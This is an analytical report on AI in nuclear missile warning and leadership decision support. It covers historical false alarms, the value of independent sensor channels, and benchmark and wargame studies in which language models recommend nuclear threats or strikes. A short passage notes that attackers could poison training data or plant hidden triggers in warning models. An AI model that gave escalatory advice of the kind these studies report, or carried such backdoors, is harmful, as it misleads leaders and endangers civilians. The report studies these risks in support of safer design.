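Using two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics only helps if their data also stay separate until people compare them. In 1980, the warning satellites and the coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four main command posts. The northern radars that watched for intercontinental missiles sent data only to NORAD, the North American air-defence command, which analysed it and passed the results to the other three posts. A fault in NORAD's computers could therefore corrupt the northern radar evidence for all three at once.

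### Four false alarms

A new American radar at Thule in Greenland reported a large missile attack on 5 October 1960. It was picking up the moon rising over Norway. The radar calculated distance from the delay between a pulse and its echo, and its designers had planned for objects a few thousand miles away. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return. By then the radar had sent more pulses, so the computers matched the echo to the wrong one and calculated a much shorter distance. By a widely repeated account, the computers rated the attack as 99.9 per cent certain. The United States had no working network of infrared satellites to check against, but officers knew that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, and they dismissed the warning within minutes.

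On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed hundreds of Soviet missiles heading for the United States (UPI, 2019). Simulated attack data had got into the live computer system. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, a technician had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the system sent its contents across the nuclear command network. Staff contacted the radar sites, which were not detecting an attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* says NORAD needed only three minutes to realise and correct the error. Finding the cause took much longer, and a review board's report describes four months of testing and analysis (NORAD, 1980).

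The false alarms of June 1980 came from a component that had no part in detecting missiles. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. On 3 June a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles, then 200 and, a few minutes later, 2,020. In less than two minutes the command had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. An airborne command post in the Pacific later took off.

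Officers suspected an error almost immediately. The boards that displayed the missile count also had indicators for the satellites and radars, and these showed nothing. The numbers also differed between command posts, and at one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles that had all already landed. Even so, the conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display, according to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false attack, so NORAD's officers couldn't see what they were sending.

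Engineers then installed a software check, which failed three days later. Hart and Goldwater explain that NORAD was running the system in its 3 June configuration to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred, and bomber crews started their engines again.

On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds in their view of the American missile fields, but the computers gave the warning their highest reliability rating. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the new system and thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He reported a malfunction within minutes, then had to wait about 15 minutes until Soviet radars would have detected any missiles. He later said he had put the odds that the attack was real at about even. His reasoning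 about the number of missiles was good, but it would have led him to dismiss a real attack if it was small.

In each of the four cases, people recognized the error from something the faulty component had not processed: Khrushchev's travel plans, a call to a radar site, a sensor indicator or an officer's idea of what an attack would look like. Software that merges all the warning information into one answer could remove that kind of check. The record is also biased toward false alarms that people caught, and four cases can't show how often people would catch future ones.

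Hart and Goldwater said the 1980 alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war, because people had correctly evaluated the false data. But they asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the State Department adviser Marshal Shulman complained after the 1979 alarm of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me".

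### How much a second alarm is worth

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why independence between warning channels matters. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack on any given day is 1 in a million, and that there are two warning channels, one using satellites and the other radar. Each detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives one false alarm every 10,000 days.

Over 100 million days there would be 100 attacks, and the satellite channel would detect 99 of them and give 10,000 false alarms. Before anyone checks the radar, the chance that a satellite alarm means a real attack is 99 ÷ (99 + 10,000), or about 1 per cent. Because attacks are so rare, even a very good sensor can give alarms that are nearly always false.

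Both channels would detect about 98 of the 100 attacks. If their errors are independent, both would give a false alarm on the same day once in 100 million days. The chance that a double alarm is real is then 98 ÷ (98 + 1), or about 99 per cent. If the radar has had time to detect missiles but shows none, the chance of an attack falls to about 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that one AI model processes both channels, and that a tenth of each channel's false alarms come from errors in that model and appear in both. There would be 1,000 shared false alarms, plus about one case where separate false alarms happened to coincide. The chance that a double alarm is real would fall to 98 ÷ (98 + 1,001), or about 9 per cent. The officers would still see two confirming sensors, and might reasonably put the chance of a real attack at 99 per cent. Even if the channels shared only 1 per cent of their false alarms,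 a double alarm would mean a real attack only about half the time.

The assumed daily chance of attack matters just as much. If it is 1 in 1,000, as it might be in a severe crisis, a single satellite alarm would mean a real attack about 91 per cent of the time. Leaders judge whether the country is in such a crisis largely from strategic warning, so an error in that warning changes how everyone interprets the sensor data.

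### VRYaN and the measurement of danger

The Soviet Union tried to automate part of strategic warning. By the early 1980s the KGB was running a computer model called VRYaN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". A 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, gives the fullest public description. The model combined about 40,000 weighted military, economic and political factors into a score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. Its designers considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 or above and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the score had fallen to about 45.

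A low score was a warning of attack only if the United States would strike once it was far enough ahead. The model depended on this assumption but could not be used to test it. Better data on steel output or missile numbers would have made the score more accurate, but would not have shown what the United States intended to do.

A related KGB programme asked officers abroad to look for signs of war preparations, such as lights on late at defence ministries and unusual blood-donor drives. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that because Moscow had asked for alarming details, his colleagues sent them without believing them. Any model that learned from such reports would partly have measured how worried KGB headquarters was.

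VRYaN is useful evidence of how a warning model can go wrong, but it doesn't show that one nearly caused a war. Outsiders don't know how much the Soviet leadership relied on the score, and the historian Simon Miles has disputed that Soviet leaders expected an imminent attack in 1983. A present-day system could read far more material and flag reports that contradict each other. But it would still have no past nuclear surprise attack to learn from, and strategic warning has no second sensor to confirm or refute a warning.

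### Shanahan's argument about false confidence

AI can now affect strategic warning without being built for that purpose. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argues that AI may give leaders false confidence in their information even if nuclear systems contain no AI.

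His argument starts with the ordinary sensors and intelligence systems that feed nuclear decisions. As armed forces add AI to these, a small error may pass from model to model and have large effects, especially if people under pressure trust the machine too readily. The people in a nuclear briefing may not know that AI helped produce the information they are given.

For example, suppose an image classifier mistakes a convoy of trucks for mobile missile launchers. A language model then writes a summary of the day's imagery that describes launchers leaving their bases. An analyst using a similar tool to search for signs of preparation for war finds the summary. The briefing seems to contain three pieces of evidence, but all of them come from one mislabelled photograph. If they persuade a president that the daily chance of attack is 1 in 1,000 rather than the true 1 in a million, a single satellite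 alarm will seem 91 per cent likely to be real instead of 1 per cent.

Intelligence services misled leaders long before AI, and Shanahan accepts that some of AI's effects may differ little from earlier ones. He gives no case in which an AI error reached a nuclear decision. But AI adds the possibility that many analysts will make the same mistake on the same day because they use the same model. Separate teams used to provide some protection against this, though they could also share a bad assumption.

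Evidence from conventional war is suggestive at best. On 28 February 2026, a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people. Agahi cites it as an example of relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence. The US military used AI to identify potential targets in that war, but this alone doesn't establish that AI caused the mistake at Minab.

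### Why a warning model might fail

There are too few real nuclear attacks to train a model on. Developers can make up for this with simulations, but these contain their own assumptions about how an enemy would behave. During the 1979 false alarm, a model trained on simulated Soviet attacks might have classified the training tape as a real attack with high confidence, since the tape was exactly the kind of data it had been trained to recognise.

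A model can perform well on inputs that resemble its training data and badly on unfamiliar ones. The rising moon at Thule and the sunlit clouds of 1983 were both unfamiliar to the warning systems that mistook them for missiles. New sensors can cause the same problem. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the US Space Force has retired its last two Defense Support Program satellites, a 1970s design, and is preparing to field a new warning network. A model trained on the old satellites' data would have to learn how the new satellites' data differ.

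Bloomberg reported in *US Space Force missile alert satellites at risk of critical defects*, carried by The Straits Times, that an internal Space Force document from January 2026 warned of a "high probability" that engineers would discover critical defects in new missile-warning satellites only once they were in orbit. The Space Force planned to launch 154 satellites and had 42 in orbit by May.

An enemy can deliberately search for inputs that fool an AI model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that attackers could corrupt training data, plant hidden triggers in the software or craft inputs that distort warning analysis. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists, several of whom worried about "good decisions based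 on bad information". An adversary might try to make a president doubt a real attack or to provoke a mistaken retaliation. Hiding an attack seems the likelier aim, because few governments would want a nuclear strike on themselves, but a third party might want to start a war between two others. Forged messages from leaders could serve either purpose.

A model's scores are well calibrated if, for instance, nine in ten of the events it scores at 90 per cent turn out to be real. Many neural networks give scores that are too high, and calibration tends to worsen on unfamiliar data, which is when an officer most needs a reliable score. Older software could be just as misleading. In 1983, the Soviet early-warning system gave a false alarm its "highest" reliability rating.

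Even a well-calibrated score is easy to misread. Suppose developers test a classifier on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events. A score of 99 per cent then means that an attack is 99 times as likely as a harmless event to produce the data. If the chance of an attack that day was 1 in a million before the score, it is only about 1 in 10,000 after it. An officer who reads the score as a 99 per cent chance of war has an estimate about 10,000 times too high, even though the classifier worked as its developers intended.

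### The case for AI in warning

The volume of false alarms is the best argument for using AI. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, which implies about five real events a month. People who reject thousands of false alarms to find those few will get tired, and may develop the complacency that worried Shulman.

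The Space Force therefore paid for software that uses machine learning to separate missiles from false tracks by comparing dozens of features, such as speed and altitude. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the software could have cut the false ones by 80 per cent without discarding any real event. The service planned to accept the software for operations by early 2025.

The trial is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the software would never discard a real launch. If the tracks had the same mix as everyday operations, only about 83 were real launches. Even with none of those discarded, the true loss rate could be as high as 3.5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The trial may have included many more real launches, which would make the result stronger. Even a loss rate of a few per cent wouldn't hide an attack by hundreds of missiles, unless the software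 rejected all of them for the same reason.

How the software treats a rejected track may matter more than its accuracy. An operator can catch a mistaken rejection if the track is still visible, but would have no reason to look for a track that the software had hidden. Sodders describes the aim as reducing the number of false events that operators see. But John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, the company developing the software, told C4ISRNET that it would mark a doubtful track and still present it to an operator for a decision. Stengel also said that developers would have to add new foreign weapons to the training data, so a missile on its first flight would be a difficult case.

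Agahi also suggests that AI could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or detect unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. The second use is relevant because equipment faults caused several past alarms. In 1980, though, a simple rule to distrust any missile count that no sensor supported would have been enough. AI would be more useful for subtle faults, such as a satellite detector that slowly drifts out of adjustment, and the problems with the new satellites suggest that there may be many such faults.

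Some of this software already processes live data. FORGE, a ground system, processes readings from old and new infrared satellites. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Operations Command Achieves Key Milestone with Operational Acceptance of FORGE Delivery* describes its latest software as faster and more automated. Its developer, SciTec, says it uses AI and machine learning to process data "across all orbits in real time". Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. If SciTec's description is accurate, his claim is now hard to maintain for missile warning. The satellites all detect infrared, whatever their orbit, so combining their data in FORGE doesn't remove the separate check by radar.

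The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, published a solicitation called *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. It invited companies to propose, by 24 September 2026, an AI system that would combine radar, satellite imagery, video and classified intelligence reports. The office wants results within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) presents the system as a tool for missile defence, where crews must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors. The solicitation doesn't mention nuclear decisions. But if the system's alerts reached a nuclear warning centre, a single system would have processed the satellite evidence, the radar evidence and the intelligence that officers use to judge how worried to be.

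### Four changes to the warning chain

The most valuable change would be to keep one confirmation channel free of any AI that the other channel uses. For instance, officers would receive radar data through software that shared no model or training data with the satellite system. The earlier example shows what this could achieve, assuming that an AI filter removes 80 per cent of false alarms, as in the Space Force trial, and still lets through every attack that the sensors detect.

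| Where the AI filter runs | False double alarms in 100 million days | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Neither channel | 1 | 99% |
| One channel only | 0.2 | 99.8% |
| Both channels, which share a tenth of the remaining false alarms | 200 | 33% |

Using AI to filter only one channel brings most of its benefit and keeps the independent check. There is a precedent from 1980, when Strategic Air Command responded to false alarms by changing its instructions so that, under most conditions, the duty officer compared data straight from the sensors with NORAD's version before alerting the bombers.

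Separate channels can miss a missile that would be detected by combining faint signals from satellites and radars. A warning centre could still use a combined system to show officers where to look, provided that nobody counted its output as the second confirmation. Buying two AI models from different companies would be a weaker solution, since both might have been trained on the same simulations.

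Displaying uncertainty is cheaper and probably less effective. The Defense Innovation Unit requires a confidence score with each output, but if the same software produces the alarm and the score, both can be wrong for the same reason. A more useful display would warn when an input is unlike the training data and give the system's past error rate on similar events. It should also distinguish detecting a missile from judging that it is part of an attack, which is a claim about intent.

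Traceable sources would help most with Shanahan's problem. If every claim in a briefing carried a record of where it came from, an officer could see that three reports of missile launchers all depended on one photograph. The Defense Innovation Unit asks for such records, along with "transparent reasoning". NORAD made a simpler change of this kind in 1980, when it added a display of what it was sending to other command posts. Shanahan also wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. As AI becomes common, a label disclosing only its use will mean very little, so the record should identify the model and the original evidence. Nobody will read a long record in the few minutes after an alarm, so most of the checking would have to happen in the days of crisis beforehand, which is also when errors in strategic warning build up.

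The most restrictive proposal would limit AI to checking sensors. It could mark a detector as faulty or a track as doubtful, but only people and conventional software could declare an attack. AI errors would then mostly make officers doubt real warnings, and would seldom create false ones. That is a good trade for a country whose forces can survive an attack and retaliate later, but a country that depends on launching its silo missiles quickly might find it unacceptable. An enemy could also try to make its missiles look like false tracks, so the AI should never delete a track or remove it from an operator's screen.

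This limit would be fairly easy to write into the requirements for a warning system, but much harder to apply to intelligence analysis, where AI tools are already used for a wider range of tasks. It would also rule out part of what the Defense Innovation Unit has asked for, since its alerts may feed automated workflows as well as human analysts.

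## AI advice on what a leader should do

A leader with accurate warning information still has to decide what it means and how to respond. Decision-support software can help by producing a summary, a prediction or a menu of options. In the ChinaTalk interview, Vaddi said Congress has promoted machine learning in such roles, for example to combine sensor data with intelligence.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, distinguish AI that advises officials from AI that acts by itself. They consider advisory AI more likely and apparently safer. But they warn that officials with too much to read may come to follow its advice with very little thought, in which case the software would in practice be making the decisions.

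### How advice can change a choice

Suppose a country is fighting a conventional war when the enemy's mobile nuclear launchers leave their bases. The president wants the option with the lowest expected harm. If an enemy nuclear attack counts as 100 units of harm, the expected harm of waiting is 100 times the probability of an attack. Striking the launchers first has an expected harm of 30 units, because some would survive and fire back. Moving bombers to safer airfields and contacting the enemy adds 2 units of harm but halves the probability of an attack.

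An analyst has noticed that the trucks carrying the warheads stayed behind, so the chance of an attack is only about 10 per cent. If an AI summary left out this detail, the president might put the chance at 40 per cent. Even if the summary were accurate, an AI prediction might wrongly rule out most of the retaliation and lower the estimated harm of a strike from 30 to 8.

| What the president reads | Wait | Strike first | Protect bombers and make contact |
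|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate briefing | 10 | 30 | 7 |
| Summary without the analyst's sentence | 40 | 30 | 22 |
| Prediction of little retaliation | 10 | 8 | 7 |

A president given only the options of waiting and striking waits after the accurate briefing and strikes after a briefing with either error. The third course has the lowest expected harm in every row, so including it would have prevented both strikes. But if a larger error led the president to put the chance of attack above 56 per cent, the president would still strike.

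A human decides in all of these cases, so a pledge to keep a human in the loop would not rule out any of them. A missing option is probably the hardest error to notice, because a president can ask what evidence supports a prediction but has no particular reason to ask about an option nobody has mentioned.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested how language models answer questions about what a leader should do. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. The team's experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme and deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. They varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, then ran each prompt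 five times on each of eight models, which gave 380,560 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, the model had to recommend one of five options to a nuclear-armed state: not escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force. The researchers shuffled the order of the options on each run and did not define a correct answer.

The share of escalation answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers chose threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Anthropic's Claude never chose it. Google's Gemini recommended not escalating most often (58 per cent) but also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9 per cent), so a single aggressiveness score would describe it badly.

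The models were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts, and the figure ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek, another Chinese model, to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of prompts, the same model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear answer in others. Part of this inconsistency comes from the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The researchers set it to 1. A lower setting would probably have produced more agreement but not necessarily better advice, since Gemini was both the most consistent model and the one most willing to use nuclear weapons.

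The models' advice varied widely by country. Averaged across models, the nuclear share was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and about 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this variation may be appropriate because states have different doctrines. In a sample of answers the researchers read, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But the differences would matter if an American officer asked a model to play an adversary and predict its next move. The model might portray North Korea as three times as ready for nuclear escalation as the United States in an identical situation, and nobody knows whether that ratio is right.

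Framing had a smaller effect. The researchers added a sentence saying that the country's survival was at stake, then another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. A threat to national survival is a legitimate reason to change one's advice and the mere mention of a strike is not, but the experiment can't separate their effects because the two sentences always appeared together.

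A model's record on escalation also poorly predicted its other advice. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but declined arms-control cooperation more often than five of the seven other models. A government that chose a model for its restraint in crisis tests could therefore get unhelpful advice in the negotiations meant to prevent a crisis.

### Payne's crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 games in which AI models led two fictional nuclear powers through a whole crisis instead of answering one question. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had each pair of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play six games, and each model also played once against itself.

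On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Both sides moved at the same time. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an "accident" would raise it by one to three steps. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

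Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. This figure may overstate actual use because it includes every choice at or above the first nuclear strike on the list, and two of the higher steps are only threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the accident rule raised a lesser choice, a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other. The models sometimes reduced the level of force, but none chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

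GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against other models but won 75 per cent of those with a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 to 900 on a scale where all-out war is 1,000. Deadlines seemed to cause the change, but the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the two causes. The result is still a good reason to test any advisory model under the time pressure it would face in use.

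The games also tested prediction, one of the three jobs of decision support. By Payne's measure, the models forecast the opponent's move correctly between 51 and 66 per cent of the time. The measure is generous because it counts any forecast within 50 points as correct. A model that predicted large military exercises, which score 40, would be counted as correct even if the opponent launched a full-scale assault, which scores 80. The models made their worst errors when accuracy mattered most. On the last turn of one game, for example, Gemini predicted a conventional mobilisation because GPT-5.2 had so often held back, but GPT-5.2 chose nuclear strikes.

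The rules made escalation attractive. The side that chose the higher escalation step generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game. The rules counted territory and military losses but not civilian deaths. All seven scenarios included warnings of dire consequences for losing or backing down, and one included the statement that "success requires decisive nuclear action". It is therefore not very surprising that the models never made concessions. Payne replies that the instructions can't have dictated the results, because the three models behaved very differently under the same instructions. This fairly defends his comparisons between models, but it doesn't show that the overall level of nuclear use would be similar in other settings.

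*The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) greatly overstates the evidence when it says this research "proved that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo".

Another experiment shows how much a test's design can affect a model's advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a fictional nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. Launching guaranteed victory, and the models were told that their leaders expected them to win. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in at least 93 per cent of runs in every version of the test. In the benchmark, the same model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its escalation answers.

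Touchent mainly studied the effect of language. When the country was already winning and had no need to launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. In a follow-up that kept the prompt in English and the facts of the crisis the same, it recommended a launch in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language, so switching languages would not be a dependable safeguard.

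### Earlier wargames and an attempt to reduce escalation

The first widely cited experiments date from 2024 and used models that developers have since replaced. Rivera and colleagues used one model at a time to run eight fictional nations, each of which chose from 27 possible actions every day for two weeks. All five models tested escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they chose to use nuclear weapons.

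*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, who played through a Taiwan Strait crisis in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models simulating similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of 21 actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10 and GPT-4o chose 9. The models could be more aggressive than the experts in some respects, such as using a new AI weapon, but they were also more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon. Their simulated debates showed a "farcical harmony", and describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. This suggests that models may be poor at predicting how a particular foreign leader will behave.

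These studies don't establish McGuire's claim to ChinaTalk that AI is substantially more prone than humans to use nuclear weapons in wargames. Neither Payne nor Jensen's team had human players for comparison, and Lamparth and colleagues' game had no nuclear options.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested whether ordinary users could make the advice less escalatory. They reran a simplified version of the two-week game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. They changed one thing at a time and ran the game ten times for each change.

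| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| About 50 words of advice on how escalation happens | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh objectives against the risk of a bad response | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

With the de-escalation instruction, nuclear actions fell from an average of 0.08 per nation per game to none. That is about six fewer nuclear actions over ten games, which is encouraging but a small number. Every version of the game still escalated to some degree.

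Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment gives good evidence that a short instruction can greatly change a model's advice, at least for one small model in one scenario. But it didn't measure whether the nations achieved their aims, so it can't show whether the model's judgement improved or it simply became more passive. And if fewer than 50 words can halve the escalation score, a hurried officer who asks for options that "restore credibility" may unintentionally raise it.

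### How much the tests can show

All these experiments put models in invented crises, and most made them choose from a fixed list. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a similar test of military decisions, acknowledges that its list may have encouraged aggression because 15 of its 30 options involved physical force. Jensen's team checked for this problem by adding "None of the above" to a sample of questions. The models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions to them. They also chose it in 14 of 24 arms control answers, each time proposing conditional cooperation. Forced choices therefore seem to approximate the models' advice tolerably well in crises but poorly in diplomacy.

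Game designers can also have good reasons to make nuclear use likely. Vaddi pointed out that a game about restoring peace after a nuclear strike needs somebody to launch one. Counting nuclear launches in such a game would reveal very little about the players.

None of the tests had a correct answer, and a nuclear threat might sometimes prevent a war, so a rate of 23 per cent isn't necessarily worse than 8 per cent. The findings on inconsistency are more useful because they don't depend on there being a correct answer. If a model recommends a nuclear threat on one run and restraint on the next in the same crisis, the facts of the crisis can't explain the difference.

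There is no public evidence that any state asks these models whether to threaten or use nuclear weapons, but Elbaum and Panter report that developers are building language-model tools to help senior officials plan for scenarios and draw up courses of action. A military system would have its own instructions, documents and perhaps further training, any of which could make it behave differently from the public model. The experiments are therefore a reason to test the complete system before use, but they can't show how likely it would be to recommend a strike.

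### Changing how options reach the president

One possible rule would bar AI-generated options from the emergency conferences that precede a launch decision. The president would see only options that people had prepared and reviewed beforehand, and any changes officers made themselves. The United States already has prepared strike options, so the rule would do little harm in a sudden attack, when nobody would have time to examine a new plan.

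The rule's drawbacks would be greater in a long war. Prepared plans go out of date as forces move and targets disappear, and Vaddi doubts that people could keep track of it all in real time. A sensible exception would let software work out which targets earlier strikes had destroyed, because officers can check the results against imagery. The exception would not extend to recommendations on what to do next, because these depend on political aims and officers have nothing comparable to check them against. The rule would also have to cover plans prepared beforehand. Otherwise staff could generate an option with AI and present it days later as a prepared one.

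Requiring at least one option to delay and one to de-escalate is easier, and it would supply the third course missing from the invented crisis. In Payne's games, the models had eight concessions available and never used one, so merely listing such options may achieve nothing. A president might also ignore an option included only as a formality. Each option would need to be prepared as thoroughly as a strike, with a plan for what to tell the adversary, who would make contact, what the forces would do in the meantime and when the decision would come back to the president. Winnefeld's delayed launch order would meet most of this standard. The extra options would take up time in a briefing that may last only a minute, so presidents would have to learn them in advance.

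Nazir and Imtiaz describe a more automatic version called "default-to-delay", in which unusual data would slow the system down instead of speeding up the alarm. This is attractive for a state whose weapons can survive an attack. But a real attack might also produce unusual data, and an enemy that knew the rule could send strange signals to gain time. It would be safer if the software recommended a delay and explained why, and officers decided whether to accept it.

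Staff could also put the same question to a model several times, or to several models. Asking enough times is a good way to expose unstable advice. If a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five, staff would have about a 33 per cent chance of never seeing that recommendation in five runs (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), but only about a 1 per cent chance in 20 runs.

Taking a majority vote across several runs of a model would be a mistake, because it reduces random variation but strengthens the model's existing tendency. With five independent runs, a majority would recommend a nuclear option 6 per cent of the time if each run had a 20 per cent chance of doing so, but 68 per cent of the time if each run had a 60 per cent chance.

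Using different models helps if they make different errors. The benchmark suggests they may, since 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly on escalation. But seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea, and that agreement could reflect similar training data. Disagreement is therefore more informative than agreement, and it should lead staff to set the AI's advice aside. Staff should look for it mostly in exercises and approval testing, well before a president has to make a decision.

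The remaining proposal is for human staff to write their own assessment before they see the AI's, because someone who has read a fluent summary will find it hard to notice what it left out. In the invented crisis, an officer working from the original reports might well have mentioned the warhead trucks, and someone comparing the two assessments would have asked why they differed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) suggests, from an experiment with 236 West Point cadets, that training may help staff weigh the AI's version sensibly.

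No experiment has tested this arrangement in a nuclear setting, and it has two clear weaknesses. The human assessment is independent only if the people writing it work from original evidence, and Shanahan worried that AI may already have shaped the reports they receive. The human assessment also takes hours, so it suits a crisis that builds over days but would be impossible in the ten minutes after an alarm. If the two assessments conflict, staff should send both to the president with the disagreement at the top, because merging them into one text would remove the warning that the second assessment is meant to provide.

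## What human control of a launch decision requires

Governments have mostly responded to worries about AI in nuclear decisions by promising that a human will stay in control. This could mean that a human gives the launch order (authority), or that the human can refuse to give it, whatever the software recommends (freedom to refuse). It could also mean that the human has enough time, and enough information from outside the software, to tell whether the recommendation is right (informed judgement).

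A president could have full authority over a launch and be free to refuse it, but be unable to judge whether to launch. In Blair's timeline of a missile attack, the president has about seven minutes to decide. If a single AI system had processed all the sensor data, every adviser on the call would be repeating its conclusions, and the president would have no particular reason to refuse.

Something similar happened in conventional war in March 2003, when an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq as a missile. The Patriot crew shot it down, killing both airmen. A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and lacked communications equipment that would have given them a fuller picture of the airspace. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. A human fired the Patriot and was free to hold fire,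 but had very little time or information to judge whether the classification was correct.

### What governments have promised

The main commitments differ in how much of the decision chain they cover.

| Commitment | Wording on human control | Part of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Warning, advice and carrying out the order |
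| France, the United Kingdom and the United States, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Warning, advice and carrying out the order |
| China and the United States, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out the president's decision | Carrying out the order |
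| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems | The whole system |
| Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 | No AI for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | The decision |

The 2022 wording is broader than it looks because it covers actions "critical to informing" a decision. Taken literally, it would require human involvement when an AI filter hides doubtful missile tracks from operators or a language model shortens an intelligence report for the president. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on much narrower wording two years later. Under that wording, an AI system could assess an attack, write the options and brief the leader, as long as the leader made the decision.

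None of these texts specifies how much time or evidence the human needs. Shanahan also points out that the three governments' 2022 paper doesn't mention AI. A draft of the State Department's declaration on responsible military AI contained nearly the same sentence, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Shanahan calls the international consensus an agreement "in principle rather than in practice".

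AI already does "informing" work. In March 2026 the commander of STRATCOM called AI and machine learning "now integral" to its mission because they help analyse large streams of data, according to Daryl Kimball's speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026). How much of that analysis reaches a nuclear briefing isn't public.

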